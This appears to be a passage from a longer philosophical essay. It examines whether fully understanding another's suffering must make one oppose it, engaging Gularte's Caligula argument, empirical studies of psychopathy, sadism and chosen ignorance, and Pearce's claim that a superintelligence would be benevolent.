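Gularte (2023), in *Suffering is bad*, argues that no sadist could understand his victims completely. He considers a coherent Caligula who knows in vivid detail what his victims feel, and who enjoys their suffering more the better he understands it. Gularte claims that anyone who fully understands that someone else is suffering, and who forms any evaluative attitude to it, must be intrinsically against it, meaning against it because of what it is and not because of its effects.

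Gularte begins with people's attitudes to their own suffering. Some people enjoy certain physical pains, such as the burn of very spicy food, but it is natural to say that they aren't really suffering, or at least that they would suffer more if they didn't enjoy it. By a suffering experience, he means a whole experience with a specific degree of overall emotional unpleasantness. He suggests thinking of grief or sadness rather than physical pain, because people can sometimes feel physical pain without minding it, for example after long practice in meditation or after a brain injury. Some philosophers think that a person can suffer without experiencing anything, because some objective feature of her has been damaged. Brady argues against this view in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*. The view makes no difference to the test choice, since the million find their suffering unbearable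 and so must experience it.

Gularte also assumes that valuing something involves feeling. If someone says he is against racism but would never feel any distress about it, he isn't really against it. To value a thing intrinsically, a person must be able to feel good about it while fully aware of its essential features. The essential feature of suffering is how it feels. So to value his own suffering intrinsically, he would have to feel good about it while it was just as unpleasant as before. Gularte says he can't, because feeling good about it would make the whole experience less unpleasant.

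Suppose a man's suffering has a strength of 8, and he starts to take delight in it with a strength of 3. If we can simply subtract the delight from the suffering, his experience now has an unpleasantness of 5. He may value this milder suffering, but he no longer has the suffering of 8 that he was supposed to value. If he were against his suffering instead, it would remain at 8, because suffering already includes an aversion to itself.

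Caligula could agree with all of this and be glad that his victims are against their own suffering. Gularte therefore has to show that understanding another person's suffering requires something like having it. He extends the story of Mary, the colour scientist. In his version, she sees a blue sky, returns to her grey surroundings and forgets what blue looks like, although she would recognise it if she saw it again. She then seems to understand blue less well than she did outdoors, and better again when a vivid memory of the sky suddenly comes back. Gularte concludes that we fully understand an experience only while we are having it, vividly remembering it or simulating it.

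Gularte argues that fully understanding someone's experience takes more than vividly imagining that kind of experience. In Gularte's example, the biblical figure Job has bitten into a mealy apple, and two of his friends think about what he is feeling. Eliphaz vividly remembers how a mealy apple feels in the mouth and tells himself, in words, that Job is having an experience of that kind. He knows what kind of experience it is, but he could think this with only the dimmest sense that other people have experiences at all. Bildad imagines the same texture, but what he imagines directly represents Job's particular experience, much as readers of a gripping biography find themselves feeling what its subject felt. Philosophers call this way of representing an experience, by means of an experience of one's own, a token phenomenal concept. On this view, only someone who represents Job's experience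 as Bildad does can fully understand it.

Gularte compares this to memory. When you vividly remember a burrito you ate last week, something like its taste is in your mind now and represents the taste you experienced then. With Job, the represented experience belongs to another person rather than another time.

Suppose Caligula is torturing Job, and Job's suffering has a strength of 8. If Caligula fully understands it, he has an unpleasantness of 8 in his own mind that represents Job's. If he then delights in it with a strength of 3, his overall unpleasantness falls to 5, so he is enjoying something milder than Job's suffering. If his delight reached 8, his experience would no longer be unpleasant overall, and it could not represent Job's suffering at all. So, contrary to what was supposed, his delight cannot grow with his understanding.

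According to Gularte, if one part of Caligula's mind registered the agony while the rest enjoyed it, only that part would understand Job's suffering, not Caligula himself. In a unified mind, both feelings affect how the whole experience feels. Caligula can never be sure that his simulation is exactly as strong as Job's suffering, but this doesn't matter, because delight would weaken the simulated suffering whatever its strength.

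Gularte thinks that suffering is objectively bad if everyone who fully understood it would necessarily be disposed to be against it. The strong claim doesn't depend on this inference, but it does depend on the argument about Caligula. PhilPapers, an online index, added the paper in December 2023 and lists no citations of it, although its listings can lag behind the literature. David Pearce has used similar reasoning about superintelligence.

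### Whether delight must dilute agony

The argument has to exclude indifference as well as delight, because in the test choice an agent could keep its money and let the million suffer without being cruel. Gularte says that a neutral attitude would also make suffering less unpleasant, but simple addition doesn't explain why, since 8 plus 0 is still 8. His point about aversion suggests a better explanation. Suppose 2 of the 8 units come from the sufferer's aversion to the suffering itself. If he became truly indifferent to it, only 6 units would remain. Street's calm man seems to change in this way every Tuesday.

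Delight is harder to exclude, because Caligula could compensate for it. Suppose he simulates a suffering of 11 and takes a delight of 3 in it. His overall unpleasantness is 8, the same as Job's, and he is still delighted. Gularte discusses a similar case involving a person's own suffering. A man is stung by an insult about his hair while enjoying a lollipop, and the unpleasantness outweighs the pleasure by three to one. Later the lollipop is gone, but he takes just enough pleasure in his own suffering to keep the ratio the same. Gularte agrees that the man now values a suffering as unpleasant as the earlier one. But Gularte says that this is a new experience, partly made up of the man's liking for it, and that the man never came to value the old one.

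That answer is less convincing for Caligula. He has to represent Job's suffering, which remains an 8 whatever happens in Caligula's mind, and a simulation that starts out too strong can end up accurate. Gularte could reply that the two experiences still differ because Job's suffering doesn't contain any delight. But in his argument he considers only the overall unpleasantness of Job's suffering. If he required a match in every detail, compassionate people would also fail to understand Job, since their experience includes a tenderness towards him that Job's own may not.

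To add more delight and keep his simulation accurate, the compensating Caligula would have to add just as much pain, so he could never have a better time than Job. He isn't obviously impossible, since people such as mountaineers put up with misery for things they value. But if feelings combine as Gularte thinks, nobody could understand everything and also have a wonderful time, as most people imagine Caligula would.

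Perhaps feelings don't combine that way. An essay published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, argues that feelings such as joy, love and excitement are real but that none of them is the opposite of suffering. If so, 3 units of delight might not cancel 3 units of agony, just as a sweet taste doesn't cancel a loud noise. Feldman and Hazlett argue in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* that it is sometimes appropriate to be ambivalent, which they define as having inconsistent desires and leaving the conflict unresolved. So a person who wants someone's pain both to stop and to continue might not be confused.

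Gularte needs delight only to make suffering at least a little milder in every case, not to subtract from it exactly. This is plausible for human beings. A mourner who laughs at a story about the dead man usually feels slightly better for a moment. But the strong claim covers every possible mind, including any in which delight and agony could coexist without affecting each other. Gularte could say that such a mind is not really unified. But if that is true by definition, Caligula's defender can ask why a sadist needs a unified mind.

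The argument is stronger for extreme suffering than for milder pains. Someone who finds his suffering unbearable can hardly enjoy anything, so a Caligula who simulated that suffering faithfully would probably be unable to gloat. But he might also be too distressed to have any considered attitude, the same difficulty faced by the adviser who had to feel agony and judge it at the same time.

### Whether understanding has to be live

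Gularte says his conclusion depends on the premise that we fully understand an experience only while we are having, remembering or simulating it. He thinks this premise is the one most in need of support. Colin Marshall and Atiq, whose projects he considers closest to his own, also hold that a callous person lacks something that facts alone cannot supply.

Marshall's *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018) uses "being in touch" with a property to mean experiencing it in a way that reveals what it is like in itself. Marshall argues that only compassion can put us in touch with other creatures' pains and desires. A callous man could know every fact about someone's pain and still be like a person who has read all about a painting but never seen it. Atiq thinks such a man lacks acquaintance. Gularte uses "understanding" more broadly, to include every kind of improvement in someone's grasp of a thing.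 If being in touch and acquaintance are such improvements, Gularte's fully informed agent has both.

The three accounts leave a sadist different ways to avoid helping. On Marshall's account, he is missing something valuable but may not care. On Atiq's, an agent who wants to keep its knowledge of the pain has no feasible option except to help, but a sadist might not want to keep it. On Gularte's, it makes no difference whether Caligula wants to understand Job. He can look away whenever he likes, but then he is no longer the all-understanding sadist that the counterexample requires. Atiq and Gularte also disagree about empathy. Atiq thinks it falls short of acquaintance, while Gularte thinks a simulation is enough for full understanding, provided it represents the other person's actual pain.

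Caligula might alternate all afternoon between faithfully feeling Job's agony for a minute and gloating over it for the next. Gularte can reply that while Caligula gloats, he no longer fully understands the agony. He compares such people to someone who lectures others about a film that he hasn't seen or only dimly remembers. But a critic who saw the film last night remembers it better than that, and so does Caligula a minute, or even a second, after feeling the agony. If a memory one second old is enough for full understanding, an all-understanding sadist is possible. If it isn't, hardly anyone fully understands the things they love, since people go on loving a piece of music when they aren't listening to it.

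A defender of the strong claim can't easily insist on the stricter standard. If alternating rapidly between suffering and judging is enough to make the adviser fully informed, it is enough for a Caligula who does the same. A defender who denies that it is enough must give up one of the better defences of the Understanding premise.

In the test choice, the alternating Caligula might save the million if he had to choose during a minute of agony but not during a minute of gloating. Like the man whose preferences change at midnight, he has preferences at one time that conflict with his preferences at another. The defender could stipulate that a fully informed agent has the agony vividly in mind when it chooses. This would solve the problem, but few people would accept such a demanding standard for other choices. A patient can be well informed about an operation without feeling its pain when she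 decides whether to have it.

The number of victims is a further problem. An agent that meets only the modest version of the Understanding premise, by sampling a few agonies and counting the rest, understands nearly all of the million only as Eliphaz understands Job. It knows what kind of experience they are having and adds, in words or numbers, that they are having it. Gularte's argument allows such an agent to be indifferent to them. To understand them all as Bildad understands Job, the agent might need a million live simulations, which is the version that looked doubtful. Perhaps one simulated agony could represent all the others if the agent thought "a million of these", but it isn't clear whether this would represent each victim's own suffering. Gularte can leave that open, because his argument is only about the fact that someone is suffering, but a defender of the strong claim has to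 say more about the million.

### Nietzsche's doubt about the badness of suffering

Delon raises a more radical doubt about whether suffering is bad in itself. He draws on Friedrich Nietzsche, who thought of much suffering as a feeling of resistance. On this view, people want to overcome obstacles as well as reach their goals, so they have reason to value the resistance too. In Delon's summary, Nietzsche holds that an episode of suffering is valuable when it can become part of an aesthetically compelling story of achievement that required overcoming resistance. If so, nobody can determine the episode's value until the story has developed.

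If a well-informed Nietzsche could hold this view, that would count against Parfit's prediction of agreement. Parfit answered that Nietzsche was subject to distorting influences, such as a taste for exaggeration, and had only tried to believe that suffering is not bad. Delon finds the textual evidence for this questionable. Parfit's answer also makes his prediction hard to test, because he could treat any persistent disagreement as a sign that somebody's judgement was distorted.

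Gularte can accept much of what Nietzsche says. A mountaineer who values her frostbite as part of the story of her climb doesn't value it simply for how it feels. Hookom (2011), in *But What Kind of Badness?*, uses grief to argue that some particular pains are not unconditionally bad, and Brady, in *Suffering as Experiential*, holds that suffering can have intrinsic value because some forms of it are themselves virtuous motives. But a widow who wouldn't want to give up her grief likewise values it as a response to losing her husband. She would hardly want a pill that gave her the same feeling while he was alive.

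Delon's second objection concerns how anyone could know that suffering is bad. Street asks how faculties shaped by evolution could have led us to values that exist independently of us, since animals that hated being injured would have left more offspring whether or not pain was really bad. One popular answer is that we know by introspection that suffering is bad. *On the Intrinsic Badness of Suffering*, a blog essay, defends a version of it. Its author says that badness seems to him an obvious and essential part of suffering, that we should believe what seems true unless we have evidence against it, and that beliefs about our own experiences are among our best justified. He concedes that this won't persuade anyone who sincerely reports experiencing suffering as neutral. Delon draws on cognitive science and Nietzsche to argue that introspection is too unreliable to give us this knowledge.

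This affects Gularte too, though less than it affects people who claim to perceive badness directly. His argument depends on liking one's suffering always making it milder, and the main evidence for this is what people notice about their own feelings. In the cold-water experiment, volunteers misjudged how much pain they had felt only minutes earlier, so people might also be wrong about how delight changes agony.

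The Nietzschean view could also lead an agent to let the million suffer, depending on how the agent reads Nietzsche. Delon says Nietzsche insisted that not everyone can make something good out of suffering. An agent who accepted that reading would have little reason to let the agony happen, since few of the million would turn years of it into an achievement. But Delon also mentions John Richardson's interpretation, that Nietzsche wanted to make every case of suffering good, including the physical agony of people who cannot overcome it. An agent with that outlook could dislike how agony feels and still keep its money.

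### Opposing suffering without preventing it

Even if Gularte's argument succeeds, its conclusion is weaker than the Opposition premise. He allows that an agent who fully understands someone's suffering might feel the agony, including the aversion, without forming any evaluative attitude to it, as newborn babies presumably do with their own pain. He also argues only that people who understand suffering are *disposed* to be against it. An agent could have this disposition and never act on it or even feel opposed, just as a fragile glass might never break.

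Gularte also does not argue against valuing suffering as a means to something else. An interrogator could fully understand a prisoner's agony, dislike it for its own sake and continue because he wants the information. Caligula could do something similar if he loved power and valued his victims' screams only as the best proof of it. Gularte leaves open whether his argument is compatible with retributive punishment, so an agent might also let the million suffer because it believed they deserved to. He does not address what anyone is morally required to do about suffering.

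Caligula's opposition to Job's suffering need not be strong. Although he feels an 8 himself when he understands Job, he can end his own discomfort by looking away. Gularte requires only that someone who disvalues a thing would feel something against it in the right conditions, however faintly.

A faint dislike could be enough in the test choice if the agent had only a little money at stake. A million victims can make up for very weak concern, as with the agent that gave a stranger's agony a billionth of the weight of its own, but only if the dislike grows with the number of victims. An agent that felt the same slight regret about a million victims as about one might well decide to keep its money.

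In the test choice, the Caligula who loves power would have to give up what he enjoys most to save the million. Suppose he feels 1 unit of dislike for each victim's agony but gets 2 units of satisfaction from having caused it. With a million victims, he feels a million units of dislike and two million of satisfaction. Adding more victims would only strengthen his motive to let them suffer.

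## Real people who know about suffering and do not act

The ideally coherent Caligula is imaginary, and philosophers disagree about whether he is possible. A real person who fully understood someone's agony and let it continue for no good reason would refute the strong claim. People who understand a good deal and still don't help are weaker evidence against it, but they matter for the tendency claim, which is about human beings.

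### Psychopaths and moral judgement

Researchers have often looked for such people among offenders with psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include lack of empathy, grandiosity, impulsiveness and persistent antisocial behaviour. Most of these researchers use Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An assessor interviews the offender, usually reads their file, and scores them 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, such as callousness or superficial charm. The common cut-off for psychopathy is 30 out of 40.

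Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, tested 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, along with 35 healthy Dutch men. Each man read 21 dilemmas and, for each one, answered yes or no to a question of the form "Would you do this?" Seven dilemmas involved impersonal harm, like flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The other 14 involved personal harm, like pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups said yes more often when the harm was impersonal, and the groups did not differ significantly. They also gave similar answers when asked how important it is to keep a promise or not to steal.

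The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. They tested whether the men knew right from wrong, but didn't ask how they felt about the people in the dilemmas. They inferred the lack of care from the men's crimes and flat emotional responses. In a separate stress test, for example, the psychopathic men's cortisol, a stress hormone, did not rise significantly.

Fourteen is also a small group. In four of the 11 dilemmas where harming one person would help others, the psychopathic men said yes more often than the rest by 20 to 40 percentage points. This may be chance, but a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small. The researchers used a cut-off of 26 instead of 30, and their figures are inconsistent with even the lower cut-off. The psychopathic group had a reported mean score of about 27 and a standard deviation of 8.6. If every man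 had scored between 26 and 40 with that mean, the standard deviation could be no more than about 4, so either the table contains a mistake or some of the men scored below 26.

Other studies have mostly supported the finding about judgement. Young, Koenigs and colleagues wrote in 2012 that recent studies of explicit moral judgement had not found consistent deficits in psychopaths. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a later meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues, who found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. An older claim was that psychopaths can't tell moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tested this on 109 prisoners in 2012 and found that the men's total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they made the distinction.

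People's predictions about their own behaviour may differ from their moral judgments. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) separates what people think acceptable from what they say they would do. "Would you do this?" is a question about choice, so on this view the Dutch psychopaths should have answered differently from the other men. The two results are hard to reconcile, unless the Dutch sample was too small to show a difference.

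### Whether psychopaths understand suffering

The Opposition premise is about experiential understanding of suffering, which takes more than knowing that torture is wrong. A psychopath might know that torture is wrong only in the way a colour-blind driver knows that the top traffic light means stop. If so, he lacks experiential understanding, and a defender of the strong claim can say that full information would change him. But if he grasps how his victims feel and doesn't care, then he understands suffering without opposing it, as Caligula does on a larger scale.

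Some evidence suggests that psychopaths lack understanding of what others feel. In *Psychopathy is associated with fear-specific reductions in neural activity during affective perspective-taking* (2020), Deming, Dargis and colleagues showed 94 male prisoners pictures of two people interacting, with one person's face covered, and asked which of two faces belonged there. Those with higher psychopathy scores were less accurate when the hidden emotion was fear, sadness or happiness, and they also showed less activity in several brain regions when it was fear. In an earlier study of moral judgement by Young and colleagues, 20 psychopathic prisoners judged accidental harms more permissible than 25 other prisoners did. The researchers attributed this to a failure to appreciate what the victim felt.

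If this is right, the Dutch dilemmas may have been the wrong test. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles of moral reasoning, while psychopathy mainly affects judgements about causing distress. A psychopath could then give a normal answer to a trolley dilemma and still see little wrong with frightening someone.

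The main evidence on the other side comes from Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*. They compared the brain activity of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other participants as they watched short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. At first the participants just watched. Later the researchers asked them to watch again and try to feel what the people in the films were feeling. Finally, the researchers touched and slapped the participants' own hands to find which brain regions were active when they had these experiences themselves.

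When the psychopathic offenders just watched, these regions responded less than in the comparison group. The difference became much smaller when the offenders tried to empathise. According to Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013), the researchers concluded that psychopaths may have a normal capacity for empathy but a weaker tendency to use it. This could explain how a psychopath can be charming until he gets what he wants and callous afterwards, though nobody has established that psychopaths switch empathy on and off in this way outside the laboratory.

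Shane and Groat (2018) found a similar pattern in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*. They showed unpleasant and neutral pictures to 67 people on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the checklist. When participants simply watched, the high scorers showed less activity than the others in most brain regions involved in emotion. When the researchers told everyone to intensify their feelings, activity rose in all the groups, and participants' own ratings of their feelings broadly matched the scans.

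Neither experiment proves that psychopaths can understand suffering from the inside. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation of Meffert's results "somewhat speculative" because the results are purely neural. Shane and Groat point out that Meffert's offenders might have been thinking harder about the other person's pain rather than feeling more. They tried to avoid this by asking people to intensify their own emotions, but a person can work up disgust at a picture of a wound without feeling anything for the wounded man. Results also differ between laboratories. Deming and colleagues cite a study by Jean Decety and colleagues in which psychopathic offenders took the perspective of someone in pain and still showed less activity than other offenders in brain regions involved in empathy.

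In *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, Keysers and Gazzola suggest that the propensity to empathise may best predict whether people help at a cost to themselves. The strong claim concerns an agent that already has full understanding, not just the ability to acquire it, so a psychopath who could imagine his victim's terror but never does is not a counterexample. A psychopath who is empathising because someone asked him to is a more interesting case. Meffert's offenders were in that position, but the researchers didn't give them an opportunity to help anyone.

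### Doubts about the diagnosis

Both interpretations assume that psychopathy is one condition with one explanation. Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan (2018), introducing a journal issue on the subject, write that philosophers and scientists are now challenging many assumptions they once took for granted. In the same issue, the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen argues that the checklist may count many people as psychopaths who aren't, which would explain why so many findings conflict. In a 2020 review, Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths found little support for the common belief that people with high scores are especially dangerous, untreatable and without conscience. Larsen's book *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025) criticizes the diagnosis at greater length.

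If Larsen is right, some of the men in these experiments may have lacked understanding, others may have lacked concern, and some may have been ordinary criminals with bad records. We could then learn little about any of them from the group's average. Philosophers on both sides of the dispute over amoralists would also lose a favourite example. A sceptic about the diagnosis can accept that callous people exist but deny that a score of 30 identifies a kind of person who knows and doesn't care.

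### Sadists and what they need to know

Unlike people who are merely indifferent to suffering, sadists seek it out. In 2013 Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus published two experiments on "everyday sadism", meaning a taste for cruelty in people who are neither criminals nor patients. In one, 71 volunteers chose between four jobs: killing bugs, helping someone else kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or putting up with icy water. About 27% chose to kill and another 27% to help. Those who chose to kill dropped woodlice with names such as Muffin into a modified coffee grinder, which sounded as if it were crushing them, although a hidden barrier kept them safe. These volunteers had the highest average scores for sadism, and among the sadists, those who killed reported more pleasure than those who chose another job.

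In the other experiment, participants could blast loud noise at an opponent who never did the same to them. When this was easy, several unpleasant traits predicted who would do it. When participants had to complete a boring task first, only those who scored high for sadism were willing to do so. They took on a small burden to cause suffering, whereas the agent in the test choice would have to take one on to prevent it.

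The review *Sadism and Personality Disorders* describes newer studies with bugs and noise blasts in which the coldhearted part of psychopathy was the main predictor of enjoying the grinder. It adds that people who score high for sadism on questionnaires don't always behave sadistically. Perhaps some of the bug-killers enjoyed the machine and didn't think about the bugs.

A person can't enjoy cruelty as such without believing that the victim suffers. In eight studies with 2,255 participants, reported in 2019, David Chester, Nathan DeWall and Brian Enjaian found that sadistic people's pleasure in aggression depended on thinking that their target had suffered. But believing that someone suffers is much less than fully understanding their suffering. In Gularte's terms, the sadist need only know about Job's pain as Eliphaz does, and there is no evidence in these studies that he feels it as Bildad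 does.

There are some signs that sadists feel less than other people. Unpleasant images normally strengthen the startle reflex, but *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* reports that they had little of this effect on people who scored high for sadism. Low empathy doesn't fully explain sadism, however. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* found that people high in "affective sadism" reported more pleasure at others' emotional harm even after the researchers controlled for empathy, although the effect was modest.

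Gularte's argument predicts roughly this, since he thinks nobody could fully understand agony while having a wonderful time. Chester and his colleagues also found that sadists' moods were worse after they had been aggressive. But volunteers who blast strangers with noise are far from ideally coherent, and researchers can't ethically let anyone torture a person. The studies show that people can be cruel with little understanding of what their victims experience, but leave open whether they could still be cruel if they understood it fully.

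### Pain that does not matter

In psychopathy and sadism the suffering is someone else's, but a few patients with brain damage are untroubled by their own pain. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described this condition, called pain asymbolia, in 1928. According to *Pain asymbolia*, a German-language history of the condition, Schilder documented eleven cases within two years. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the total reported so far at about 30.

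These patients can recognise a painful stimulus as painful, but they hardly react to it. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* quotes the original description of a woman who never pulled her arm back forcefully or turned away when doctors pricked, struck or pinched her. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six more patients, who did not withdraw from painful stimuli anywhere on the body. All six also ignored threatening gestures, and five did not react to verbal threats.

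Neurologists have not settled the cause of asymbolia. Berthier's patients all had damage to the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, but the damage often extended into neighbouring areas. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that nobody has replicated the finding that insula damage causes asymbolia, and describes a man who lost much of his insula on both sides and was still distressed by pain. The known patients' behaviour is striking, but there are few of them, and philosophers have relied on them heavily.

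If their reports are accurate, a person can be directly acquainted with a pain and not want it to stop. That would refute the claim that everyone who knows what pain is like is against it, but not the Opposition premise, which is about suffering. On Atiq's definition, a pain counts as suffering only if the person also feels an aversion to it. The woman in the 1928 case had pain but, as far as anyone could tell, did not suffer from it. If the million people in the test choice all had asymbolia, they would need protection from injury, but they would not be in agony.

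The philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2015 that asymbolia doesn't even show that pain can lack its usual unpleasantness. He thinks these patients have lost the ability to care about their bodies, which would explain why threats don't bother them either. On this view, their pain has its usual character but doesn't move them, because they don't care about the bodily harm it signals. This should worry a defender of the strong claim. If even a person's own pain moves him only because he already cares about his body, then simulating a stranger's pain might move him only if he already cares about the stranger.

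### Choosing not to know

Ordinary people can also avoid acting on knowledge by not acquiring it. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang demonstrated this with a game in 2007. In the basic version, a participant could take $6 and leave an anonymous stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. Fourteen of the 19 participants (74%) chose the equal split.

In the hidden-information version, participants saw only their own payoffs of $6 and $5. The stranger's payoffs were either the same as in the basic version or swapped, in which case taking $6 was also best for the stranger. Participants could find out which by clicking a button for free, but 14 of the 32 didn't. For 16 of the 32, the hidden payoffs were the same as in the basic version, and only 6 of these participants (38%) chose the equal split. Many people who would have been fair if they had known the facts took the extra dollar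 when they could avoid finding out.

Later experiments have confirmed the effect on a much larger scale. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in many games of this type. It found that 40% of participants avoided easily obtainable information about how their actions would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when experimenters told them the consequences.

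If the whole drop of 15.6 points comes from the 40% who chose not to know, telling them would have changed the choices of about two in five of them. The others would have made the same choice either way, whether selfish or generous.

Vu and colleagues argue that many people avoid the facts because ignorance gives them an excuse to be selfish and still think well of themselves. They found that people who chose to look were about seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people who were given the facts by default, which suggests that those who already care are more willing to find out. In an earlier summary of the project, Vu gives the real-world example of people in Norway who profit from oil and avoid noticing what it does to the climate.

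This is the best evidence so far for the tendency claim, because the experimenters changed only what people knew, and their behaviour changed with it. A fully informed agent also can't use ignorance as an excuse, since it knows all the consequences whether it wants to or not. But participants in these games learn about sums of money, not experiences, and being generous often costs about a dollar. And if information works mainly by making selfishness embarrassing, it might have no effect on an agent with no self-image to protect. In the basic version of the original game, 5 of the 19 participants knew exactly what the stranger would get and still took the $6.

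### Knowing the better and doing the worse

Those five may have wanted the dollar more than they wanted to be fair. But people also seem to fail to do what they themselves think best, and Socrates denies in Plato's *Protagoras* that this ever happens. Most people, he says, believe that someone can know what is best and do something else because pleasure, fear or love has overcome him. He asks them to suppose that the good is pleasure and the bad is pain. A man who eats what he knows will make him ill would then be choosing less pleasure over more for the sake of pleasure, which is absurd. Socrates says the man has measured wrongly, because pleasures close at hand, like nearby objects, look larger than they are. Someone who had mastered the art of measuring them would never knowingly choose the worse.

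This argument would establish the strong claim's Action premise, and perhaps Priority too, but only for an agent who counts everyone's pain. The pleasures and pains in Socrates' example are the agent's own. A perfect measurer who cared only about himself would see that giving up a little money would make him worse off and that the agony of the million would not, so he would keep his money without making any error of measurement.

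Aristotle says in the seventh book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates' view plainly conflicts with how people behave. He explains the behaviour by distinguishing between having knowledge and using it. Someone who is asleep, mad or drunk has knowledge in a sense but can't use it, and strong desire can put a person in a similar state. A drunk man can recite the verses of Empedocles, and a beginner can string together the sentences of a science, without really understanding the words. Similarly, a weak-willed man who says "I know I shouldn't" as he reaches for food may be reciting words he doesn't really understand.

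This concedes a lot to Socrates. Aristotle himself remarks that Socrates' conclusion seems to follow, since desire doesn't overcome knowledge in the full sense. A defender of the strong claim could argue that, in the test choice, someone who can repeat that a million beings will be in agony for years but keeps his money knows this only in the way a drunk man knows the verses of Empedocles he recites. But elsewhere in the same book, Aristotle describes people who deliberate, reach a decision and then fail to stick to it because of what they feel. Scholars still argue about whether such people lose their knowledge at the crucial moment or knowingly act against it.

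Aristotle's weak-willed man at least wants something else, but Michael Stocker, in his essay *Desiring the Bad* (1979), described people who see the good clearly and don't want anything much. Tiredness, illness, despair or a sense of futility can leave a person with little desire to pursue something he believes is as good as ever. One of Stocker's examples is a politician who in his youth cared deeply about suffering people all over the world and worked to improve their lives, but now cares only about his family and friends. He remembers his past and knows that he could still do a great deal to help, but he no longer wants to.

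The politician is a problem for the strong claim whether being against suffering means judging it to be bad or being moved to stop it. In the first sense, he is against suffering but does nothing, so the Action premise is false. In the second, he knows about the suffering but isn't against it, so he counts against Opposition, provided he understands the suffering well enough.

A defender will say that he doesn't. Perhaps the suffering was vivid to him when he was young and is now only a fact he remembers. This may be true of the politician, but it is less convincing as an account of all Stocker's cases. Some depressed people can think of little except how much misery there is in the world, and find that the thought makes it harder to get up. The defender could stipulate that a fully informed agent never gets tired or loses heart, but energy and hope aren't information, and the strong claim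 is about what understanding does on its own.

### What a human counterexample would need

No human being has full information, so a defender can dismiss all of these people as insufficiently informed. Sometimes that is reasonable. For example, Deming's prisoners were worse at recognising fear, and Dana's participants didn't click the button. It isn't reasonable when the only evidence that someone lacks understanding is that he didn't help, because that makes the claim true by definition and untestable. A fair test would have to measure understanding separately from helping, and researchers currently have only brain scans, emotion-recognition tasks and people's reports, which don't always agree.

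Even if everyone who was told about a stranger's pain had tried to relieve it, that would show only what human beings are like. Most people already have some sympathy and some concern for their reputation, and Hume would say that information merely directs these motives. Vu's results fit Hume's account as well as they fit a theory in which understanding creates the motive to help.

The best way to distinguish between these explanations is to study people who lack the usual spontaneous concern. Researchers could ask psychopathic offenders to empathise with a person in pain, as Meffert did, and then let them give up some money to end the pain. If the offenders paid as often as other people, but much less often when nobody had asked them to empathise, that would be good evidence that understanding can give people a new motive, at least in the case of human beings. If they kept the money even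 though they could describe the pain accurately and their brains responded normally, they would be the closest real example of Caligula found so far.

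## A superintelligence that can feel from every point of view

People understand one another's suffering imperfectly, so a defender of the strong claim may prefer to test it on a mind without human limits. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants biotechnology to abolish all suffering, describes such a mind in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012). His "full-spectrum superintelligence" would far surpass us in understanding experiences as well as in science, mathematics and planning. Pearce argues that it would have to be benevolent. If he is right, a sufficiently intelligent agent would have the understanding that the strong claim requires, and that understanding would make it care about suffering.

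### From intelligence to benevolence

Pearce admits that benevolence and intelligence seem unrelated at first. The idea of a malevolent God isn't obviously incoherent, and some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care. But he thinks IQ tests measure only a narrow part of intelligence, such as finding patterns and following rules. He would judge a mind's intelligence by how adequately it represents the world, which is a matter of degree.

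In *The Mind of David Pearce*, an interview quoted in the blog post *Empathetic Super-Intelligence*, Pearce says that what it is like to be someone else is as much a property of nature as the mass of an electron. Someone who knows all of physics but not what agony feels like is therefore ignorant of something real, and a superintelligence, by definition, isn't ignorant. Pearce also thinks that agony is disturbing by nature, so a mind that represented it adequately would be disturbed by it. A full-spectrum superintelligence would represent everyone's agony, so Pearce concludes that it could not wantonly hurt anyone, "whether by neglect or design". Letting the million suffer to avoid a small sacrifice would presumably count as neglect.

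In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his comments on the forum LessWrong, Pearce defends the Impartiality premise with the example of Jane, who wants a hamburger. A cow's desire not to have its throat slit is far stronger than Jane's desire for the burger, but Jane feels only her own. Pearce compares her to someone who keeps drinking with friends although she knows that tomorrow she will want, even more strongly, not to have a hangover. Both act on the weaker preference because it is more vivid. Pearce thinks that an ideally rational agent would satisfy the stronger one, and he blames Jane's mistake on an illusion, useful to our ancestors, that each of us is the centre of the world.

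Unlike Jane, the drinker will have the hangover herself, so she already has a reason to care about it. Jane might know exactly how strong the cow's preference is, believe that nobody is the centre of the world, and still want the burger more. Pearce has to say that Jane is then mistaken about the world, but it is hard to say which of her beliefs is false.

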